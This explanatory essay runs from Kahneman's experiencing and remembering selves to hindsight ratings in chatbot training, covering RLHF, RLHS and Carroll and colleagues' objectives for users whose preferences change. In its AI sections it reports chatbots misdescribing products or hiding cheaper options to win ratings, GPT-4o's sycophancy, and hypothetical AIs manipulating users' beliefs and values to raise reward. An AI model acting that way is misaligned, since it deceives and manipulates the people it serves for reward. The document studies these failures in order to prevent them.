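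Someone who cares only about how moments feel could still support the longer procedure, because remembering and dreading are also felt moment by moment. Suppose the extension adds 6 units of discomfort, from three minutes at a level of 2. If a less unpleasant memory of the procedure then spares the patient 20 minutes of dread at a level of 0.5 before their next appointment, it saves 10 units. *Back to Bentham?* allows for such effects, and gives the example of a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories. If the memory makes the patient more willing to return, catching a cancer early could also prevent far more suffering than the extension causes. In these cases the memory is useful for its effects, even if it is inaccurate.

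Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that their theory applies only where a separate value judgment has made experience the relevant standard, and they don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. Most people would use that standard to choose a dentist's anaesthetic, but few would use it to choose a career. The paper rejects the claim that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them, but it doesn't argue that officials should overrule people who remember badly. It suggests that the value of freedom and the danger of abuse are better reasons for leaving people alone.

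### The shape of a life

In practice the remembering self makes the decisions, because people can only choose based on what they remember and expect. This gives it control but not authority. The man with amnesia, for example, decides which toaster to use, but that doesn't make the shock any less bad for him.

The philosopher David Velleman gives a stronger argument that people care about the course of their lives as well as the sum of their moments. In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), he compares a life that starts badly and keeps getting better with one that starts well and keeps getting worse. Even if both lives contain the same total well-being, most people would say the improving one is better.

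Velleman thinks this is because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not because later years simply count for more. Suppose two people each have ten miserable years of marriage, followed by equally long and equally happy periods. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, while the other works through the problems and builds a good marriage. The first may look back on those ten years as a waste, but for the second they helped bring about the happiness. Velleman concludes that how well a life goes as a whole depends on more than how well each moment goes.

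He therefore has to reject the condition that improving one part always improves the whole, whatever the other parts are. Kahneman and colleagues defend this condition by assuming that instant utility already includes any effect of the order of events. For example, reading in the afternoon is more pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the person's reports that afternoon will reflect this. But a reconciliation in the twelfth year of a marriage can't change how the third year felt. If it changes what the third year was worth, a sum of reports made at the time can't include that change.

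Fred Feldman, a philosopher who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, replies that people usually enjoy seeing their lives improve, and that this enjoyment counts toward a life's total pleasure. If two lives contained equal amounts of every kind of enjoyment, he would accept that they were equally good. He thus keeps the view that a life's value is the sum of its pleasures, but rejects the intuition that makes Velleman's example persuasive.

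Even if Velleman is right, the remembering self doesn't have final authority. Whether the bad years helped to produce a good marriage is a fact about the marriage, and the couple can be wrong about it. A wife may believe that hardship brought them closer when they actually started getting along because her husband found a job he liked. Her account is evidence about the shape of their life, but it may be as inaccurate as the students' memories of the cold water.

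### Critics of counting feelings

Feldman also disagrees with Kahneman about what to count. In *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* (2010), he argues that happiness consists in being pleased about things rather than in having pleasant sensations. In one of his examples, Dolores has been in severe pain for a long time, and a new drug greatly reduces it. She is still in some pain, but she is delighted with the improvement. If a researcher asked only about her physical sensations, her score would be below zero, although she is happy. This objection gives no special standing to what Dolores remembers later. Feldman would still add up moments, but they would be moments of being pleased or displeased.

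Anna Alexandrova's objection gives hindsight more support. In 2005 she argued that Kahneman's total is a poor measure of *subjective* well-being, because people can have good reasons to reassess a past experience. Suppose a man spends a very enjoyable evening making fun of an absent friend, and learns the next day that the friend was in hospital. He accurately remembers how much he enjoyed himself, but no longer thinks the evening was good for him in any way he cares about. Kahneman's total would still include all of that enjoyment.

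Valerie Tiberius argues in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) that people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed in what they value, as long as those values suit them. Nearly everyone values enjoyment, so feelings matter, but so do friendship, work and much else. On this view, a climber who was cold and frightened for most of a week may still have had a good week. That depends partly on whether she did what she set out to do, and neither her feelings on the mountain nor her pride afterwards can settle it alone.

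### Kahneman's later view

Kahneman moved away from the idea that well-being is a sum of moments. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that he identified with his remembering self and that his experiencing self was like a stranger to him. He asked readers to imagine that they would lose all their photographs and memories of their next holiday when it ended. Many people say they wouldn't bother to go. He concluded that a theory of well-being must consider both selves, because what people want for their lives and what they live through both matter.

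In a 2018 interview with the newspaper Haaretz, Daniel Kahneman said he gave up studying happiness partly because people didn't seem to want it in the sense he had been measuring. He thought they wanted to be satisfied with themselves and their lives.

What people want is relevant to what is good for them, but doesn't settle it. Someone may refuse a holiday they would forget because they take holidays largely for the memories, without thinking that a week of unremembered pleasure is worthless. Forgotten pain is harder to dismiss. Parfit's hospital patient hopes his ten hours of agony are already behind him, but even he would presumably prefer that they had never happened.

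### Wrong by the rater's own standards

Comparing two options side by side can help show whether a surprising judgment is a mistake or reflects something people value. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of a short and a long trial like those in the cold-water study. Almost everyone chose the short one. When people rate such descriptions one at a time, most follow the peak-end rule instead. So they already believe that extra pain makes things worse, but don't apply that belief when they rate an episode on its own. Velleman's readers can see both lives at once and still prefer the one that improves. They may be wrong about what makes a life good, but they haven't overlooked anything in the comparison.

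Some cases are harder to classify. In 2001 the psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to rate the life of a fictional woman who had been extremely happy until her sudden death. Adding five pleasant but less happy years to her life lowered the ratings. This could be the same error as in the cold-water study, or people might really think that a life is better if it ends at its happiest point. But few of them would turn down five more pleasant years for themselves, which makes an error more likely.

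Most of the students in the cold-water study remembered how long the trials had lasted but didn't use that information when they made their choice. They also hadn't come to like pain in the few minutes before choosing. A later self can therefore lack evidential authority about an experience it had minutes ago, even when its values haven't changed and it remembers the facts well.

Asking someone else who was there may not correct for a person's neglect of how long an experience lasted. In an earlier colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated closely with the patients' own (0.67), and the doctors neglected duration in the same way. Their judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to the length of the procedure.

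Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average. Suppose a student says the short trial lasted 60 seconds with an average discomfort of 8, and the long one lasted 90 seconds with an average of 7. If asked which trial was worse, he may well say the short one. But multiplying his own answers gives a total discomfort of 480 for the short trial (60 × 8) and 630 for the long one (90 × 7).

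## Hindsight labels in AI training

Psychologists collected the students' discomfort ratings in the cold-water study to understand how people judge pain, whereas companies that build AI chatbots collect ratings to change how the chatbots answer. These companies usually ask for a rating straight after the answer, before the user has acted on it. Developers can also train on hindsight labels, which are ratings people give after learning an answer's consequences or seeing a simulation of them.

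### How ratings change a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's developers then score the model's responses to a prompt and adjust the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people's judgments, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

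People can't score every response the model writes during training. They compare a limited number of pairs and pick the better response in each, and developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each response a score, and a standard formula turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(people prefer the first) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is about 73%. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The score doesn't record why people preferred a response, so accurate and flattering answers can both earn high scores.

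An answer can also earn a good rating by making the user too hopeful. Someone who has just asked a chatbot which television to buy hasn't watched it yet, so her rating of the answer depends partly on how good the chatbot led her to expect the television to be.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A small group of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

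Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over their value judgments and personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues point out that people may like to defer, so the finding doesn't prove that the ratings were mistaken.

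### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters what would happen after an answer before asking what they think of it. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It starts from a definition of how well things go for the user after the conversation:

U = Σ_t γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

- *s_t* is the state of the world at step *t*, and *a_t* is what the user does then.
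- r is how good that step is for someone with the preferences θ.
- γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for a little less.
- The sum runs from the end of the conversation to a point N steps later.

The foresight value is the U that the user should expect if everything they believe after the conversation is true. The hindsight value is the U predicted by a world model, which is a program that simulates outcomes. The world model estimates the facts about the product without using the conversation, so the chatbot's answer can affect what the user buys but not those estimates.

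Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a shopper's needs. Buying it is worth 0.8 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot tells her the true odds, the foresight value of buying is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.64, so she doesn't buy it. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 95%, the foresight value rises to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.71. The hindsight value of buying is −0.64 in both cases, so training on hindsight values removes the reward for exaggerating that training on foresight values creates.

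Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes because real ones take time and bad advice would hurt real people. The world model may be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't increase that error by giving a more optimistic answer.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method on three tasks, in which a chatbot advises someone who is shopping, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot has the full list, though some features are unspecified, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has an absolute requirement and may also want the lowest price.

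Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer, simulate the outcomes and judge which of two chatbots had given better service. They compared its judgments with people's on ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten majority votes are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model was a reasonable substitute for people in simple shopping decisions.

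The researchers also calculated a "true utility" for each decision. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and falsely described it as 8K, while the one trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

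In one version of the shopping task, training on immediate ratings brought average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings brought satisfaction to 0.41 and true utility to 0.18. With a smaller, less accurate world model, hindsight ratings still gave a true utility of 0.12. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings again raised customers' satisfaction but worsened their choices, and training on hindsight ratings improved the choices.

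### The study with 200 participants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them a shopping scenario with a requirement to meet. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, then chose whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, a decision the researchers used to measure regret.

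| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After people learned what they had bought, one chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the other's barely changed.

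This is good evidence that people judge shopping advice better when they know whether it was true. But the researchers told participants what they needed, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes, which is too little time for their preferences to change.

### One set of preferences

The foresight value and the hindsight value use the same preferences, θ, so they can differ only because the user and the world model have different beliefs about the facts. In this theory, hindsight only adds facts, and the label has evidential authority about whether the television meets the shopper's needs. Because the theory contains only one set of values, there is no need to choose between an earlier and a later self's values.

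The rating scale in the simulations fits this assumption. The simulated customer was instructed to give a 1 to a chatbot that provided misleading information and a 5 to one that was accurate and very helpful. Anyone who learns that the television isn't 8K can better judge the chatbot on that scale, whatever they think about televisions.

Liang and colleagues also prove that with enough hindsight, a rater's choices come as close as we like to those of a rater who sees the whole future. Stopping after N steps can change the difference in value between two futures by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible step. If γ is 0.9 and steps range from −1 to 1, the limit is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. (The proof also assumes that raters tend to choose the future with the higher total, which the peak-end experiments give some reason to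 doubt.)

The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, which makes a longer wait look like a pure gain. If those preferences change at step twenty, a user who rates the advice at step fifty has more facts but also different values. The extra delay makes their label better informed, but the label no longer measures what they wanted when they asked for advice.

### Two top ratings, a year later

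Suppose Marta asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and buys the one it recommends. Owen, a music teacher, asks whether he should leave his school for a job selling property. He cares much more about music than money. Over several months, the chatbot keeps describing teaching as a job for people without ambition. Owen takes the sales job and comes to care mostly about income and status. A year later, both rate the advice 5 out of 5.

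Marta's rating shows that the television met the need she had stated. If she had known all this in the shop, she would have agreed that the advice was good. Owen's rating shows that he approves of his life by his current standards. He may also have learned something, for instance that he enjoys negotiating, but his rating doesn't show how much of his approval comes from learning and how much from his new values.

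The reward model receives the same score for both, so training on these labels encourages accurate product information and also the kind of talk that made Owen value what the chatbot was steering him towards.

Sharma and colleagues draw a similar contrast using the example of a development project that would clear a forest. An AI system could lead someone to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into thinking that economic needs should override protecting it. Someone with the false belief could visit the site, see the trees and lower their rating of the advice, while someone whose values had changed could see the same trees and still be pleased with it.

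People can sometimes recognise in hindsight that advice went against their values. Some Claude users regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They could regret the messages because they still had, or had recovered, values that the messages didn't express. Owen no longer has the values that would lead him to object. So the more completely advice changes someone's values to ones that favour it, the better its hindsight label is likely to be.

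### Giving the choosing self the same facts

One way to tell the two labels apart is to ask whether the choosing self, given the same facts, would have agreed with the later rating. This is easy for Marta, because her requirement was clear before she bought anything, but for Owen somebody would have to record what he cared about when he first asked.

Suppose Owen had given music 70% of the weight and income 30%. A year later, a friend uses the facts to score the sales job 2 out of 10 for music and 9 for income, and estimates that teaching would have scored 8 and 4. With Owen's original weights, sales gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 and teaching gets 6.8. If he now gives music 20% and income 80%, sales gets 7.6 and teaching gets 4.8. Both calculations use the same facts, so the ranking reverses only because the weights changed.

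Failing the test means that Owen's rating can't count as a correction of his earlier judgment, but it doesn't prove that his new weights are worse. A heavy drinker who comes to value his health might also fail, and few people would want a chatbot to keep following his old priorities. If developers reward the answer anyway, they give Owen's later self practical authority and need a separate argument for doing so.

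Simulation has an advantage over waiting a year because the rater sees the consequences within minutes and judges them with much the same values as before. But a simulated year may leave out whatever Owen could learn only by living through it. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects interact over a long time. They also suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's preferences, which would help with differences between people but not with changes in one person.

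Developers can also base the label on what later happened instead of on the later self's opinion. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to forecast events in the news using only information from before they happened. A separate program that didn't see the forecasts then checked whether each event had happened. The reward for a forecast with probability p was log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't, so an 80% forecast received −0.22 if the event happened and −1.61 if it didn't. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this training reduced the model's average squared error by 27%.

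A person's later values can't change whether an election took place. Labels like these could help a chatbot predict Owen's income or how often he would play music, but they couldn't show how much either should matter to him.

### The options nobody chose

A hindsight rating usually covers only the outcome that occurred. In the study with 200 participants, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked someone out of buying a television that met the requirement, that person had learned nothing new that would reveal this when they rated again.

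Liang and colleagues describe a failure that shows how a chatbot can benefit from this gap. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it, paying $180 more than B cost. A rater who learns only about A sees a suitable dishwasher and may never discover that the chatbot left out a cheaper one.

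The researchers also ran simulations in which the rater got complete information about all three options, and found that satisfaction and true utility then aligned. A shop can supply that information about dishwashers, but nobody can supply it about the year Owen would have spent teaching. If he had stayed, he might also have given the advice 5 out of 5. Howard recommends comparing both futures for decisions about children, but that requires a record of the future that didn't happen. A world model could simulate that future, but someone would still have to choose whose values to judge it by.

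### What developers have published

After the GPT-4o update failed, OpenAI promised to collect more than immediate reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* commits the company to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but does not explain how it would measure that satisfaction or train on it. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. None of OpenAI's three posts describes training a model on judgments that users gave days or weeks after a conversation.

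Whether people return is a poor substitute for those judgments. Marta might never come back because her television works, and Owen might come back every day because he now relies on the chatbot for reassurance about his sales figures.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google describe the same shortage of delayed evidence across the field. They write that current training relies heavily on real-time judgments of individual responses, and that evidence about long-term effects rarely reaches the people shaping a model. Diary and panel studies are hard to run on a large scale. It is also hard to know which of a chatbot's answers, if any, caused a change in someone's life, because so much else happens in the meantime.

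*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would train on them only after checking that they measured something worthwhile. Anderson and colleagues accept that such answers can be biased and sparse, and that collecting them raises privacy problems. They think comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by preferring those that left people with less regret, would take the most resources. Training a program to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation would take fewer.

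Regret has the same weakness as Owen's 5 out of 5, because a chatbot can reduce it by giving good advice or by changing what people regret. Anderson and colleagues also suggest measuring progress towards users' goals, which would offer more protection if the company recorded the goals before the chatbot gave any advice. Owen would have listed music first. But people also revise their goals for good reasons, and a company that let Owen update his list after six months would need a way to tell whether he had reconsidered on his own or the chatbot had persuaded him.

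## AI objectives when the user's preferences change

Owen cared most about music when he first asked for advice and most about money a year later, so a developer who wants the chatbot to serve him has to decide whether it should follow his earlier or later priorities. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They introduce it with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food, and the assistant can't obey both requests. Like Ulysses, she gave an order about her own future orders, but unlike him, she isn't under a spell when she tries to reverse it.

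### A model in which the user can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total score. The model has only one reward function, so it can't represent a user whose preferences change.

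Carroll and colleagues add the user's changing preferences to get a dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of preference parameters. Each θ in it stands for one way the person might evaluate what happens.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that action a_t, taken in state s_t with a person whose preferences are θ_t, leads to state s_{t+1} and preferences θ_{t+1}.
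- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person with preferences θ gives to that step.

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Any θ can also score any step, including steps when the person has a different θ. The model can thus represent both what Hare calls Owen's now-for-then preferences about next year and the then-for-then preferences he will have when it comes.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every reachable θ, meaning every θ the person could come to have under some policy. Marta's television case is unambiguous if she would want an accurate answer whatever happened to her, but Owen's case is ambiguous.

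The model does not separate learning from a change in values, because θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count a new belief as a new reward function, but they doubt that current methods for learning people's preferences can distinguish the two.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state or stays in it. He scores each action as follows:

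| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, he objects to the first batch and welcomes the other two.

| Preferences used to score the steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
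|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| His initial ones | 3 × (−100) = −300 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| His final ones | 3 × 100 = 300 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| A conspiracy theorist's | 3 × 100 = 300 | 3 × (−100) = −300 |

Only Bob's initial preferences and a conspiracy theorist's provide a fixed standard for comparing the two policies. Scoring by Bob's final preferences applies a different standard to each policy, because he ends up as a conspiracy theorist under one and as himself under the other.

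Carroll and colleagues use cases like this to compare eight objectives, or ways of deciding which policy is best.

| Objective | How it assesses the AI's actions | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences he has then | Show conspiracy theories |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences he ends up with | Show conspiracy theories |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences he starts with | Do nothing |
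| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences he would have had then without the AI | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how his preferences develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by his current preferences | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer chooses | Depends on the designer |
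| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of preferences must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Do nothing |

Five of the eight leave Bob alone, but each of those five gives worse results in other cases.

### Judging by the final self

Final reward relies on the familiar argument for hindsight, that people usually refine their wants over time and can best judge a course of events when it is over. But the AI's actions help shape the later self who does the judging. In a second version of Alice's story, developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

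Converting Bob maximizes final reward even if the AI acts only once, because the converted Bob scores that step 100, whereas the unconverted Bob would have scored inaction 10. This would be true even if he had originally scored the first batch of conspiracy theories at minus a million, because the calculation doesn't use his initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them and an answer may already have flattered or misled them. A longer delay gives the AI more opportunity to change the rater. A chatbot has a few paragraphs in which to influence someone who rates an answer immediately, but it had a year with Owen. (RLHS, which simulates the consequences, avoids this problem in theory by assuming that the user's preferences stay fixed.)

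### Judging by the initial self

Carroll and colleagues show two ways an AI can have a reason to change a person, even if its score depends only on what the person wanted at the start.

An AI may have reason to stop people's preferences from changing, a problem called reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. The optimal policy under those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he somehow recovers, to convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because each time he would ask for more of the same.

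The paper also describes lock-in in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player wants a high score but also has a favourite job, and doing a job makes them like it more. Suppose a player who enjoys only delivering finished soups walks past some onions and could easily put one in the pot. This would raise the score, but it would also make the player like working with onions a little more. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has reason to block the way. A robot that maximises real-time reward has reason to keep the player away from the plates instead, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who has learned to love onions gets to do their favourite job more often.

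An AI can also serve someone's initial preferences by changing them. Suppose Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two. By his initial preferences, drinking one unit scores −1 and drinking two scores 0, so an AI serving those preferences should make him anxious. Once anxious, Charlie scores drinking two units at −5, because he is worried and still short of his target. An AI could likewise push a would-be poet into a life he will hate, if he now wants to write poems even if he later stops wanting to.

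Charlie's initial self gets exactly the amount of water he wanted. But the reward function leaves out any wishes he had about how to get it, such as a wish not to spend his days worrying. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about which preferences to have, and suggest adding these to the model.

### Judging each moment as it comes

Real-time reward scores each moment as the person judges it at the time and adds up the scores, much as Kahneman's total utility does. Recommendation systems that use clicks as their reward come close to this, because people click according to what they want at the time. But an AI can raise the total by making someone easier to please.

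Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple class of cases, where a person has two possible sets of preferences, nothing is random, and the AI's change to the person is irreversible. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person. For Bob, three steps are enough. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20.

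A defender of real-time reward could say that if conversion were so bad for Bob, he would have given it a lower score. Bob would need to score the first batch below −170 to make doing nothing better over three steps, and below −8,900 over a hundred. But if Bob may exaggerate to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist may raise his own score of 100 in reply, and neither has any reason to stop exaggerating.

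Myopic reward counts only one step at a time, which removes the incentive to invest in changing someone. It can still reward influence that gets immediate results. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less, so a myopic system chooses it every time, while one that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A system may choose one video at a time but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user will keep watching. Under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining that system on the results leads to the same policy as long-term planning.

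### Staying out of the way

Natural shifts reward evaluates the AI at each time by what the person would have wanted then if the AI had done nothing. This allows for growth, so it avoids the worst of lock-in. But people can also change for the worse without the AI's influence. If a gambler's habit would have deepened anyway, the AI should serve the deeper habit under this objective. The objective doesn't rule out manipulation either. Charlie would have gone on wanting two units of water if left alone, so it also favours frightening him.

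Under constrained real-time reward, the AI must not alter how the user's preferences develop. In most of the paper's examples, the AI can meet this condition only by doing nothing. The condition would also prevent an AI tutor from giving a pupil a love of reading, or a therapy chatbot from helping someone care less about other people's approval.

With privileged reward, the designer decides which preferences are right, perhaps those the person would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. The objective works if the designer chooses well, but the difficulty is in making that choice. Brandt's test for rational desires faced the same problem, because its result depended on which version of the person received the information.

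### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without deciding which self is right. A policy π must satisfy this condition for every reachable θ:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

EU_θ is the expected total score according to the preferences θ, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to some preferences and at least as good according to all the rest. The rule never compares one self's scores with another's, so it doesn't require the common scale that was a major difficulty for Pettigrew.

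The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer that career to the other. But Taylor thinks staying undecided would be worst, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Doing nothing is the best policy by his natural preferences, scoring 30 over three steps, so any other policy would leave the self with those preferences worse off. The rule also permits only inaction whenever even one reachable self strictly prefers it to every alternative. Carroll and colleagues regard this conservatism as the rule's main weakness, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

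The rule also gives a veto to selves who exist only as possibilities, so an AI that can change people in more ways has more selves to satisfy. Suppose an AI tutor could teach a girl the violin, but could also make her hate music by ridiculing her. The girl who hates music is reachable, and she would rather the tutor had done nothing. The rule therefore forbids the lessons, even if the tutor would never ridicule her.

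In Charlie's case, ParetoUD is surprisingly permissive. Carroll and colleagues list frightening him into aiming for three units as the best policy under this rule, though they say it is hard to judge whether this is acceptable. The policy passes because every reachable version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to one. The anxious Charlie counts his anxiety equally under every policy, so it doesn't affect his comparison. The rule depends on which policy each self prefers, not on whether becoming one self is worse than becoming another.

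### Answers that change between sessions

These comparisons assume that the developer knows what each self wants, but people's stated preferences can change within days, even without an AI trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

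Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. When these people were asked the same question repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced.

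These percentages don't separate a change of mind from noise. Someone who answers A, A, A, A, B, B may have changed their mind before the third session, while someone who answers A, B, A, A, B, A probably hasn't, yet both give their usual answer four times out of six. To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

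The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their models. This put 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. Another 49 had steady answers but shifting models, and 55 had the reverse. AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though this version made more errors overall. For the unsteady group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

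People with steady answers gradually relied on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons. This matters for any training method that gives recent choices more weight. The participants were members of the public, not transplant doctors, and none of them learned how a transplant had turned out, so their later answers reflected more practice and perhaps more boredom, but not hindsight.

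### The same numbers with a different story

Reliable numbers wouldn't be enough either. Carroll and colleagues keep all of Bob's numbers but replace his story with one about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be tired and object.

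The model assigns the same numbers to nudging Diana to exercise and to converting Bob to conspiracy theories, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob. Someone could reply that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on such gaps, but doubt that developers could list every relevant fact for a system that talks to people about everything.

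*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat a person's preferences as the target, partly because it is unclear what the target would be once those preferences change. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

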